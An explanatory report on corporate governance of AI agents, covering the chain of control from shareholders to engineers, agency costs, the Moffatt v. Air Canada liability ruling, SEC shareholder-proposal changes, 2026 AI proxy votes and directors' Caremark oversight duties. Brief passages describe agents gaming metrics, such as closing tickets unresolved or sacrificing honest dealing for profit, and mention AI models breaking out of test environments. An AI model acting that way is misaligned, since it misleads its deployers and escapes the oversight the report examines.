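# How shareholders, boards and risk functions oversee and limit AI systems in large companies

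## Who controls an AI system inside a large company

The first AI systems that companies bought mostly produced text for a person to use. Newer systems, called *AI agents*, also take actions through software tools, such as changing a file or making a payment. A company that uses an agent has to make many of the same decisions it makes for a new employee: what the agent may access, how much money it may move, who reviews its work and who can remove it from the job.

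It is hard to measure how widely companies use AI agents, and the best-known figures come from surveys. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. Among respondents from companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 percent reported that their company was scaling AI agents in one or more business functions, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22 percent. The survey defines an agent fairly strictly, as a system built on a foundation model (the kind of large general-purpose model behind today's chatbots) that acts in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on its own. "Scaling" is the stage after experimenting and piloting, and respondents judged for themselves whether their company had reached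 it. Across all respondents, no more than 12 percent reported scaling agents in any single function. The 40 percent figure therefore means that many large companies use agents somewhere in their business, but it doesn't measure how much authority those agents have.

Most of these companies are *deployers*, meaning they use AI systems in their business, whoever built them. A *developer* trains the AI models that it or others use. A&O Shearman's *The Board's Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026), a law firm's briefing for directors, places most businesses in a "squeezed middle" between vendors and customers, and adds that almost all of them do some building of their own. Those that only write standing instructions for a bought model are still deployers, while those that fine-tune one (train it further on their own data) are also developers in a small way. The developer shapes how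 the model behaves, and the deployer decides what it can access. For example, a retailer cannot retrain its supplier's model, but it can refuse to connect that model to the payments system.

### What makes a system a loose cannon

An AI system in a company is a loose cannon if its owner can neither predict its actions nor keep them within the *authorised scope*, meaning the actions the company allows the system to take and the data and sums of money it allows the system to handle. A company can rarely predict the exact words that a language model will produce, but this does little harm if the system can only show a draft to a clerk.

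Inaccuracy is a separate fault from lack of control. Suppose a model forecasts demand for winter coats and misses by 15 percent on average. The company can measure that error and hold spare stock to cover it, and a buyer reads the forecast before ordering anything. If the same model places the orders itself, with no limit on how much it can order, one bad forecast can fill a warehouse with coats, even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

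A system can also meet its target without being under control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent told to "resolve tickets quickly", which succeeds by the written measure when it closes customers' tickets without resolving them. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025) considers a broader instruction, to make $1 million on a retail web platform from an investment of $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, when it must ask for consent, or whether it may pass work to other agents. Kolt expects capable agents to reach goals that are easy to measure, such as profit, by sacrificing goals that are hard to measure, such as honest dealing.

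None of this requires a malicious system or an outside attacker. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), a report on that summer's cases of AI models breaking out of test environments, draws the lesson for ordinary companies that an agent may pursue a legitimate goal in a way its users did not foresee. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer whom TechTarget interviewed, added that an agent can make one wrong decision and then base further actions on it. This is probably the most practical difference between a wrong action and an inaccurate report, because the action changes the facts from which the next action starts, while the error in the report does not grow before somebody reads it.

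### The chain of control

No single person in a large company controls an AI system. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes corporate governance as a series of questions about whom the shareholders have elected as directors and whom the directors have hired as managers. For an AI agent, the series continues with whom the managers put in charge of the rules and which engineer granted the access, and it ends with the agent itself, which is a system rather than a person.

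| Link | Power | What it gets to know | How often it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Elect and remove directors | What the company publishes or tells the annual meeting | Yearly |
| Directors | Appoint top executives; set strategy and risk appetite | Reports from management | Roughly quarterly, sometimes more |
| Executives and risk functions | Approve or stop a use of AI; write the rules for it | Test results, incident reports, summaries of logs | Daily to monthly |
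| Engineers | Grant and withdraw access; build in limits | Records of single actions | Daily, and at each change to the system |
| AI system | Acts with the access it has | Its instructions and whatever data it reads | Within seconds |

The law at the top of this chain of control differs by country. Delaware's is the usual reference because many of the largest American companies are incorporated there. The Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* and the sections after it call for an annual meeting to elect directors, with one vote per share unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Many founder-led companies have dual-class shares, which give the founders' shares extra votes. Unless the company has adopted a stricter rule, the candidates with the most votes win, so an unopposed candidate wins however few votes come in. *DGCL Sec. 211*, from a law-school casebook on the platform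 H2O, describes this election as the place where shareholders have their biggest voice, but they seldom use it to oppose directors. According to the *2025 US governance post season review* (2025), median support for directors was between 97.3 and 98.1 percent every year from 2021 to 2025, both in the S&P 500 index of large American companies and among the smaller companies of the Russell 3000.

Shareholders with a majority of the votes can also remove directors at any time, with or without cause, though at a company that elects its board in staggered classes they normally need cause. These votes affect AI systems only indirectly. A shareholder worried about a company's pricing agent can vote on the directors, who choose the people who approve the agent's rules.

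The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* requires a company's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board. In a large company, the board mostly directs, by choosing the chief executive and setting policy, and leaves the managing to officers. Every director must be a natural person, so an AI system cannot hold a seat. Directors also have a duty of oversight, which means they must try in good faith to set up a reporting system and to respond to what they learn from it.

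Directors oversee AI systems part-time. *Meeting Less, Talking More?*, by the recruitment and consulting firm Korn Ferry, reports that S&P 500 boards met an average of seven times a year, with a third meeting five times or fewer. Between meetings they depend on what management sends them, and the Delaware Code fully protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. This is reasonable, since a director can't test an AI refund agent herself, but it means the board learns about an AI system largely from the people whose handling of it the board is supposed to judge. A&O Shearman advises boards to concentrate on commercially significant and higher-risk uses and to make AI a recurring agenda item. It also considers reporting and metrics on the critical uses helpful.

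Executives and risk functions turn the board's *risk appetite*, its statement of how much risk of each kind the company will accept, into rules. Many companies divide this work into "three lines": those who run an activity, those who set and check its limits, and internal audit. If the board will tolerate only small losses from mistaken payments, the rule might be that an AI agent may refund up to $200 by itself. An engineer then implements the rule by giving the agent an account with access to the refund tool, setting the ceiling in code, and perhaps adding an *approval gate*, where the agent must wait for a person to approve its next action.

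*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* divides what the engineer grants an AI system into data access, the right to draw inferences from the data, the right to use tools and the right to act, and treats each as adjustable. Wider rights to act save the company reviewing time but expose it to more losses. A system's rights can also widen without anyone deciding that they should. If the engineer gives the agent an administrator's account because a narrower one would have taken another week to set up, the system can do far more than the rule allows. Because the rule itself hasn't changed, nobody higher up has any reason to notice.

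Boards act much more slowly than AI agents. A board that meets seven times a year has about 52 days between meetings. In that time, an agent that acts every ten seconds, around the clock, will take about 450,000 actions. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Kolt quotes, warned in 1960 of machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene". Shareholders, directors and executives can set limits beforehand or investigate a failure afterwards, but only the agent's permissions, and any automatic checks built around them, operate at the moment of the action. A fairly junior engineer who sets those permissions can therefore have more influence than any board decision over what the agent does on a given day.

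### The principal-agent problem when the last agent is software

Economists would recognise every link in this chain. A principal-agent problem arises when one party (the principal) hands work to another (the agent) and cannot fully see or steer what the agent does. Shareholders and managers are the textbook pair, employers and employees another. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided the resulting "agency costs" into three parts, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies to AI: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on binding itself to behave ("bonding"), and the loss that remains because the agent still decides differently from how the principal would have. (The word "agent" is a trap here. An AI agent is not an agent in law, where only people and legal entities such as companies qualify. The economics carries over anyway.)

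The principal-agent problem can arise even when the agent is software with no self-interest. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) explains that when principal and agent have identical incentives, a gap in information can still lead the agent to do something the principal does not want. For example, an AI purchasing agent might read a vendor's web page that nobody at the company has seen, and act on a claim that any buyer there would have dismissed as absurd.

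The available remedies differ, however. Companies steer managers with bonuses and shares, but Kolt points out that these do not influence an agent that does not value money. Building one that did would create the conflict of interest that bonuses are meant to fix. An AI agent's failures also come more often from a lack of competence than from its motives, as when a customer-service system meets a situation unlike anything in its training. Penalties fail for the same reason as bonuses. The company can still switch the system off, although that becomes expensive once the business relies on it. People cannot monitor the system as fast as it works, and a second AI system assigned to monitor it may share its weaknesses.

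Kolt makes a very strong case that incentives and penalties work poorly on AI systems, but seems somewhat too pessimistic about monitoring. A company can often run software through the same difficult test a thousand times before deploying it, make a dishonest act impossible for it, and log every action it takes. It cannot test job applicants this way or make a dishonest act impossible for most of its staff. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, bonding costs are therefore lower for AI systems, on which incentives don't work.

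*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) gives two replies to the objection that better technology could close the information gap altogether by letting engineers read what goes on inside a model. The first is that access to a model's internal states would not guarantee a reliable reading of its intent. The second is that monitoring costs money, and if it didn't, there would be little reason to delegate. The second reply holds even if engineers learn to read models well, but it is not conclusive, because companies also delegate to gain speed or skill, and they might pay for extensive monitoring and still come out ahead.

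### Why the company answers for its system

If a penalty cannot deter the software, the law needs to hold somebody else to account. The case lawyers cite most readily is a small dispute with Air Canada. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to the airline's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The site's chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that bereavement fares could not be claimed after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for the reduced fare within the week, without success. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay the difference.

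Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot. Customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. He found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it owed Moffatt a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and had caused Moffatt a loss through reasonable reliance on the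 chatbot. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada has had more attention than its legal weight justifies. Business Law Today acknowledges that it is not a court decision but treats it as a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a specialist mailing list, the law scholar Steve Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis and expected many more like it. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as one step beyond older law on pre-programmed automated tools. That reading fits the tribunal's reasoning, which would have been much the same if the error had appeared in a printed timetable.

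Air Canada's chatbot was inaccurate rather than loose by the definitions above. It gave out a wrong rule but, according to the tribunal, paid no refund and changed no booking. A company that is liable for a sentence on its website would presumably also be liable for a payment its AI system made from the company's account. But the claim in *Moffatt* rested on negligence, so another company might defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care. Nobody has settled how much care is reasonable for a system that takes hundreds of steps by itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists liability for such multi-step agents as an open question, along with how to divide blame when AI systems from several suppliers contribute to the damage.

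The tribunal decided that Air Canada, as the chatbot's deployer, owed its customer the money. Who had built the chatbot did not affect the outcome. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the system, and the tribunal did not need any to reach its decision. Air Canada would have had to bring any claim against a supplier itself.

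## What shareholders can do by voting and engagement

A shareholder who thinks a company has given an AI system too much authority can ask other shareholders to back a resolution, vote against directors, or raise the matter privately with management, but cannot order anyone at the company to reduce that authority. The resolution, called a *shareholder proposal*, is the easiest of these to follow from outside because the company publishes the text and the votes. It is usually advisory, so a board may decline to act even on one that wins a majority.

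### How a proposal reaches the ballot

In the United States, most proposals reach the ballot under Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. The rule or its predecessor has been in force since 1942, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026). It makes a company print a qualifying proposal in its *proxy materials*, the documents and voting card that go to shareholders before the annual meeting. Most shareholders vote in advance and never attend, so a proposal that is missing from the card has little chance. The process has six steps:

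1. The shareholder must have held shares worth $2,000 for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. The SEC also requires her to state that she will keep them until the meeting.
2. She files a single proposal of at most 500 words, including her supporting argument. Carpenter Wellington's *Shareholder Proposals in Proxy Statements*, a law firm's summary, gives the deadline as at least 120 days ahead. The count runs back from the anniversary of the previous year's proxy materials.
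3. She offers to meet the company between 10 and 30 days after filing. If the company agrees to enough of what she wants, she withdraws the proposal.
4. The company checks whether it may exclude the proposal, either because she missed a procedural requirement or because one of 13 grounds in the rule applies.
5. To exclude it, the company must send the SEC a notice with its reasons at least 80 days before it files its final proxy materials, and give her a copy. The burden of justifying the exclusion lies on the company.
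6. Otherwise the company prints the proposal, usually with advice to vote against it, and the shareholders vote.

The most important ground for excluding AI proposals is "ordinary business", which covers day-to-day matters that belong to management and attempts to micromanage them. A proposal to cap an AI agent's refunds at $200 would very probably fall under it. A request for a report on AI risks is less likely to be excluded, so shareholders tend to ask for reports and board structures rather than limits on particular systems. Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026) lists eight AI proposals filed for spring meetings at Alphabet, IBM, Meta and Walmart, none of which addressed what an AI agent may do by itself or how much money it may move.

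### After the SEC stopped reviewing exclusions

Until November 2025, a company that wanted to exclude a proposal normally asked the SEC's staff for a *no-action letter*, in which the staff agreed that a ground for exclusion applied and said they would not recommend enforcement action. No law obliged companies to ask, but both sides generally accepted the answer as final, according to A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026).

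On 17 November 2025 the staff of the SEC (2025) announced that they would stop answering almost all company requests to exclude shareholder proposals for the season ending in September 2026. They cited the backlog after a long government shutdown and the extensive guidance already available. A company that declared, without qualification, that it had a reasonable basis for an exclusion could still get a letter saying the staff did not object, but the staff would not examine whether the basis was sound. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals* (2026) asked the agency to reverse the policy by the end of the season. Instead, the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026), dated 14 August, ended the "no objection" letters as well, though companies must still file their notices of exclusion.

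Companies omitted 22 percent of shareholder proposals in 2026, down from 24 percent in 2025, according to *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (Westcott, 2026), although some had feared a wave of exclusions. Attempts to exclude proposals fell much more steeply, from about 42 percent of filings to 26 percent, according to *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Marchis-Mouren and Lapore, 2026), though 2025 had seen unusually many attempts. One likely reason for the drop is that a company could no longer cite the SEC staff's agreement if a proponent sued, and six proponents did sue.

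Amazon's ballot differs from this average. The figures come from *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. In 2025 Amazon filed notices to exclude 12 proposals. Shareholders withdrew three, the SEC's staff agreed with Amazon on five, and the other four went to a vote despite Amazon's objections. In 2026 Amazon filed seven notices, and none of those proposals reached the ballot. Westcott counts 13 proposals due that year, so Amazon kept more than half off the ballot.

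The absence of SEC staff rulings probably explains only some of Amazon's omissions in 2026. In 2025, the staff sided with Amazon in five of the nine cases that were not withdrawn. At the same rate, about three of the seven proposals omitted in 2026 would have gone to a vote. But Amazon filed fewer notices in 2026 and may have kept to its stronger cases, so three is probably a high estimate. According to Westcott, one of the omitted proposals concerned responsible AI, so the 2026 votes on AI exclude at least one proposal submitted to Amazon.

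### Texas thresholds and the 2027 season

Companies can also make proposals harder to file by moving to another state. Under a Texas law of 2025, a company may opt to require that a proponent hold $1 million of its shares, or 3 percent of them, for at least six months. The proponent must also solicit the holders of at least 67 percent of the shares, which means paying to reach them. For a small investor, $1 million is 500 times the lowest federal threshold. Westcott names four companies that took up this option as part of proposed moves to Texas, one of which, Weatherford, failed to win enough votes to move. Dell, by far the best known, added the requirement to its bylaws after its shareholders approved its move in June 2026. Exxon Mobil moved as well but did not adopt it. (A separate Texas provision lets companies set a minimum stake for lawsuits on the company's behalf.)

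State law would matter far more if the SEC rescinded Rule 14a-8, the federal shareholder proposal rule, as it proposed on 16 September 2026 (SEC, 2026). The agency argued that the rule exceeds its authority, intrudes into state law and may have discouraged states from writing their own rules. Without the rule, a shareholder could still raise a permissible proposal at the meeting. But she would generally have to prepare and send out her own proxy materials unless state law or the company's own documents gave her a place on the company's proxy card, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026).

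A companion change would let management use the proxies it receives to vote on a proposal it left off the proxy card. Shareholders could tick a box to withhold that power. The SEC presents the box as giving shareholders more control. The shareholder activist James McRitchie objects that a blank box would count as consent. His argument is stronger, because shareholders who leave a box blank have rarely thought about it. The SEC would also abolish the public notices that investors who aren't collecting proxies use to urge others to vote a certain way.

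Nobody knows for certain whether the SEC's proposal to rescind Rule 14a-8 will affect the 2027 proxy season. The comment period closed on 20 November. McRitchie (2026), in *Lobby Day*, warned that a final vote could come before the season begins, while A&O Shearman thinks the season is unlikely to be affected. The law firm is probably right, because such rules move slowly and a court challenge is likely. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, in *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026), expects the commissioners to approve the change eventually. Unless they do so early, Rule 14a-8 will still apply in 2027, but the SEC's staff will take no part in disputes about it.

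### How shareholders voted on AI

Counts of AI proposals differ, partly because some tallies class a proposal about a data centre's water supply as environmental. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore count 19 AI proposals filed in 2024, 18 in 2025 and 24 in 2026. Of the 24 in 2026, 15 went to a vote, proponents withdrew five and companies omitted four. Zepralka, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Proxy Season*, count 12, 18 and 20 for the same years. In both counts, no AI proposal won a majority in 2026.

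Most of the votes take place at a few technology companies. Glass Lewis calculates that AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, taken together, received average support of 21.4 percent in 2024, 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026. That looks like a collapse of interest, but at least the last part of it has a duller explanation. Proposals that came back in 2026 did about as well as before:

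- A request that Alphabet report on the risks of improperly sourced AI data went from 12.4 to 12.3 percent, and the same request at Meta from 9.9 to 10.2 percent.
- A request that Amazon report on how data centres affect its emissions targets slipped from 20.1 to 18.4 percent.

The average therefore fell mainly because it came to include other, less popular proposals. The earlier and steeper fall from 2024 is harder to explain. Support for environmental and social proposals of every kind was declining in those years, according to Westcott. AI proposals may have lost support as part of that wider decline.

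A proposal at Alphabet to make the board's audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI was among the less popular ones, with 3.7 percent of the vote. At IBM, 2.4 percent supported a request for a report on how the company removes bias from its models and whether this makes them less accurate.

The strangest figure is from Amazon, where Glass Lewis reports 0.001 percent support for a proposal to set up an AI advisory council oriented towards workers. Even a proposal at Meta for an audit of "anti-American discrimination" in hiring, one of the least popular of the season, got 0.2 percent. A note to one of Westcott's charts mentions a floor proposal at Amazon, meaning one that a shareholder raises at the meeting itself, which may explain this. If the workers' council was that proposal, it would not have been on the cards of shareholders who voted in advance, and the result would reflect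 how few supporters were in the room. Neither source confirms that the two are the same. Until somebody checks the figure against Amazon's official report of the vote, it is poor evidence of what Amazon's shareholders think about AI.

The workers' council result also lowers the average. Glass Lewis and Westcott together give individual results for ten AI-related proposals at the three companies in 2026, which average 7.6 percent. Without the workers' council proposal, the other nine average 8.4 percent. The remaining percentages are also advisers' tallies rather than the companies' own filings, but Glass Lewis and Westcott report the same results for the audit-committee and data-sourcing proposals.

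### The votes without the founders

At Alphabet and Meta, the published percentages understate outside shareholders' support for proposals the founders oppose, because both companies have dual-class shares. Glass Lewis puts the founders' share of the votes at 52.9 percent at Alphabet and 60.8 percent at Meta, although they own less than 20 percent of the economic value. If Alphabet's founders opposed a proposal, it would fail with 47.1 percent of the vote even if every other shareholder supported it.

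To estimate support among the others, suppose that every share votes and that the founders cast all their votes against. All the support then comes from the remaining shares, so

outside support = total support ÷ (1 − founders' share of the votes).

This gives about 7.9 percent (3.7 ÷ 0.471) for Alphabet's audit-committee proposal and about 26 percent (12.3 ÷ 0.471) for the data-sourcing proposal.

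| Proposal in 2026 | Company | Share of all votes | Estimated share of votes outside the founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on risks of improperly sourced AI data | Alphabet | 12.3% | 26% |
| Report on risks of improperly sourced AI data | Meta | 10.2% | 26% |
| Outside assessment of AI-generated misinformation | Alphabet | 9.3% | 20% |
| Report on data centres and emissions targets | Amazon | 18.4% | (single share class) |
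| Report on data centres and emissions targets | Meta | 6.9% | 18% |
| Report on data centres and emissions targets | Alphabet | 7.4% | 16% |
| Audit committee to oversee AI | Alphabet | 3.7% | 8% |

Full turnout is the assumption most certain to be false, since some shareholders never vote. Lower turnout among outsiders would raise the estimates. If only 80 percent of the outside votes at Alphabet were cast, the audit-committee proposal would have won about 8.9 percent of them, and the data-sourcing proposal nearly 30 percent. The estimates also assume that no founder voted in favour. Any founder's vote in favour would lower them, because fewer of the supporting votes would have come from outsiders. But founders rarely vote against their own board's advice, so the figures in the table are more likely too low than too high.

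Without the founders' votes, support for the emissions proposal is nearly the same at all three companies, between 16 and 18 percent. In the published figures, support at Amazon is more than twice as high as at Alphabet or Meta, and nearly all of that gap comes from the share structure.

### Votes against directors

Since advisory proposals do not bind anyone, a dissatisfied shareholder may prefer to vote against the directors she holds responsible. After Amazon left out the seven proposals, the SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, urged votes against members of the committee that handles governance. It named the missing responsible-AI proposal among its reasons. The directors kept between 90 and 94 percent support. (Westcott's text gives these as votes *against* the directors, which must be a slip, because it offers them as an example of how little the campaigns achieved.)

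That is a little below normal. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) gives average support for directors of 95.4 percent across the Russell 3000 and 94.3 percent at technology companies. Most large companies now require a director who receives less than half of the votes to offer to resign, according to Boardroom Alpha, but the board can refuse the resignation and keep the director.

Shareholders can be much harsher than they were at Amazon. In 2025, several Texas companies amended their bylaws to restrict shareholder lawsuits, among other changes, and in 2026 many shareholders responded by voting against the chairs of the governance committees. The vote against the chair was 57 percent at the funeral company Service Corporation International and 39 percent at Southwest Airlines. These shareholders had lost a right of their own, and no AI issue drew comparable opposition in the 2026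 season. However, a company whose AI agent had just lost a large sum of money would be a better test than Amazon's ballot.

### Proxy advisers, large funds and private talks

Funds that hold shares in thousands of companies often consult a *proxy adviser*, a firm that recommends how to vote. The two largest are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. Glass Lewis said in its 2025 guidelines that it would generally not base a recommendation on a company's oversight of AI unless a material incident had occurred. If poor oversight had materially harmed shareholders, it might recommend voting against the directors responsible. This policy lets boards organise oversight as they like, but gives them little reason to worry about an AI system that has too much access and has not yet misused it.

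The proxy adviser ISS backed the data-sourcing proposals at Alphabet and Meta and opposed Alphabet's audit-committee and misinformation proposals. Across all companies, Cooley found that social proposals averaged 34 percent support with ISS's backing and 10 percent without it. Cooley rightly calls this a correlation, since ISS and the funds may simply judge the proposals the same way. The advisers' position is also weakening. In December 2025 the president ordered the SEC to re-examine the rules for them, several states have passed laws against them, and many large investors now rely more on their own analysis.

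Some funds publish what they expect of companies. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, set out its view of responsible AI in 2023. It asked boards to take responsibility for how their companies develop and use AI, and asked companies to be open about their systems, to be able to explain them and to manage the risks. A fund with these expectations can still vote against a shareholder proposal it considers badly drafted.

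Funds and companies talk mostly in private, where outsiders can't measure the results. The five AI proposals that proponents withdrew in 2026 may have ended in agreements, but outsiders can't tell from a withdrawal alone what the company gave in return. Private pressure has also become riskier for the largest funds. In February 2025 the SEC's staff revised their guidance on ownership reports, and a fund that presses management too hard may now lose the right to file the short form meant for passive investors. Zepralka and colleagues report that many such funds changed how they engage as a result. A fund can still ask a board how it oversees its AI agents, but the fund now has more reason not to link its vote to the answer.

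Hedge funds are less reluctant to press companies for change, and in 2026 some of them pressed for more AI. Westcott describes how Starboard Value urged the travel site TripAdvisor to cut costs by adopting AI faster, and how Irenic Capital Management made a similar demand of Snap. TripAdvisor settled with Starboard and gave it four seats on a board of ten. Snap announced that it would lay off 16 percent of its full-time staff and expand its use of AI. The AI demands may not have been the only cause of either outcome, but four board seats are far more than any AI shareholder proposal has won. Some of the most effective shareholders are therefore pushing companies to use more AI rather than to restrain it.

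### What the low votes mean

Glass Lewis thinks investors increasingly expect directors to oversee AI but won't override a board unless the proponent has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution. It prefers this explanation for the low support to the view that investors do not care how companies control AI.

Support for AI proposals varies with what they ask for, which suggests that investors are not simply indifferent. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore found that proposals about the effects of AI on water, energy, climate commitments and data practices averaged between 10 and 22 percent support, while those for new oversight structures or broad responsible-AI policies generally got between 0 and 4 percent. At Alphabet and Meta, about a quarter of the outside votes went to the data-sourcing report, which is also hard to explain by indifference.

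The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of proposal differed in more than their content. ISS backed the data-sourcing proposal, which the conservative National Legal and Policy Center sponsored, while groups on the left sponsored several of the others. Two proposals on Alphabet's ballot allow a fairer comparison, because both came from left-leaning sponsors and ISS opposed both. The misinformation proposal, which asked for an outside assessment, won two and a half times as many votes as the audit-committee proposal, which would have rearranged the board's work. This is only one pair of proposals, but it is the best evidence for Glass Lewis's view that a proposal's design matters.

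Investors seem to accept a demanding proposal when they can see what they would gain from it, and to reject even a modest one when they can't, so "prescriptive" doesn't quite describe what they reject. The same shareholders at Alphabet and Meta voted on proposals to abolish dual-class shares, which would change the companies far more than a new line in a committee's charter. By the arithmetic above, about two-thirds of the outside votes were in favour at both. IBM's shareholders overwhelmingly rejected the bias proposal, although it asked only for a report. Alphabet's shareholders may also have thought that the audit committee already had enough to do, as Glass Lewis suggests, in which case they objected to giving the work to that committee rather than to oversight itself.

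There is much less evidence for the other half of Glass Lewis's interpretation, that investors expect oversight. A vote against a proposal does not show that the voter wants the same goal pursued by other means. The evidence that investors expect oversight comes from published expectations, such as those of the Norwegian fund, but a fund can publish expectations without acting on them. A large vote against directors whose company had lost control of an AI system would be stronger evidence. The closest case in 2026 was the campaign at Amazon, but it concerned proposals missing from a ballot rather than anything an AI system had done.

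## Directors' legal duty to oversee AI, and shareholder lawsuits

Shareholders who lack the votes to overrule a board can sometimes sue its directors. If a company has lost a great deal of money because of something its directors failed to monitor, a shareholder may claim on the company's behalf that they breached their duty of oversight and should personally repay the loss. In Delaware, the shareholder has to prove much more than poor supervision, and such claims rarely succeed.

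### Bad faith, negligence and bad luck

Directors can breach the duty of oversight in two ways. The first is to make no real attempt to set up a system that reports the company's main risks to them, which gives rise to a *reporting-system claim*. The second is to have such a system but knowingly ignore what it shows, which gives rise to a *red-flag claim*.

Both claims go back to *In re Caremark* (1996), a decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's court for company disputes. The case concerned a health-care company accused of paying doctors to refer patients. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted the *Caremark* test, placed it under the directors' duty of loyalty, and found for the directors. Because the charge is disloyalty, the shareholder must show bad faith. In *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, Judge Morgan Zurn (2026) collected the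 case law on this point and wrote that directors act in bad faith only if they know that they are not doing their duty.

Consider three boards, each at a company whose AI refund agent has just lost $5 million:

- One board discussed the agent beforehand and decided that a monthly sample of its refunds was enough of a check. The *business judgment rule* protects these directors. Courts presume that they acted loyally and on good information, and do not second-guess the decision because it turned out badly.
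- Another board meant to ask about the agent and never got round to it. That is negligence. If it is gross enough to resemble recklessness, it breaches the duty of care, but a company's charter can excuse directors from paying damages for such a breach.
- The last board knew that nobody reported to it on the agent, and preferred not to ask because the savings looked good. That is bad faith, which no charter can excuse, as Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) explains.

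A careless board and a disloyal one might have identical minutes that never mention the AI agent. A judge has to infer from the records what the directors were thinking, and complete silence about a vital subject is one of the few grounds on which Delaware judges have inferred bad faith.

Most of the losses that an AI agent could cause would not support a claim against directors. Zurn distinguishes business risk, which directors may weigh as they see fit, from the risk of breaking the law, where they have no such freedom. She quotes a 2022 decision in which the judge knew of no Delaware case that had held directors liable merely for failing to monitor a business risk, though he could imagine liability in an extreme case. If a retailer's agent filled a warehouse with unwanted coats, that would be a business risk, and the directors would be fairly safe even if they had hardly heard of the agent.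 They would be in more danger if the agent broke the law.

### Blue Bell and "mission critical" risks

Until 2019, it was hard to say how little oversight a board could do before a court would call it an utter failure. *Marchand v. Barnhill* gave an example. In 2015, a listeria outbreak linked to the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries killed three people and led to a full recall. According to Beresford Booth's *What Is A Caremark Claim?* (2026), the board had no committee for food safety and no process that required managers to report on it. Board minutes recorded no discussion of food safety, even while managers were receiving positive tests for listeria.

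The Court of Chancery dismissed the case, but the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously revived it in an opinion by Chief Justice Leo Strine, according to Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Food safety was "mission critical" for a company with a single product, so the board had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it.

Because the board's duty applies to risks, it is usually better to ask whether a risk is mission critical than whether an AI system is. For an online lender, compliance with lending law is mission critical whether clerks or software approve the loans. If software approves all of them, a board that receives no information about the software probably learns very little about compliance.

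Oversight claims remained hard to win after *Marchand*. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the courts' description of such a claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. Hardly any have reached trial. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Yehonatan Shiman writes that perhaps the first trial involving a public company's directors took place in July 2025, when Meta's shareholders sought $8 billion. The two sides settled on the second day. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) instead treats the Blue Bell trial of March 2026 as the first, presumably because it ran to the end. Bloomberg Law still thought it highly probable that the directors would win, although their testimony about Blue Bell's reporting system, or lack of one, had surprised the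 court.

### Teligent and Boeing

Two more recent cases show the importance of what information reaches the board. Teligent, which made generic creams and injectable drugs regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had no board committee for FDA compliance. Its audit committee dealt only with securities rules, and the chief financial officer did not act on advice to widen the committee's remit. The FDA sent the company several letters between 2016 and 2021, including formal warnings, and Teligent filed for bankruptcy in October 2021.

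In September 2025 the Court of Chancery allowed the reporting-system claim against Teligent's former directors to go ahead. Managers had told the board about some of the problems, but Mondaq reports that the court did not count this as a reporting system, because managers decided whether and when to report. The court dismissed the red-flag claim. The directors had received the FDA's warnings without a full account of what the warnings meant, so they could hardly have ignored them on purpose.

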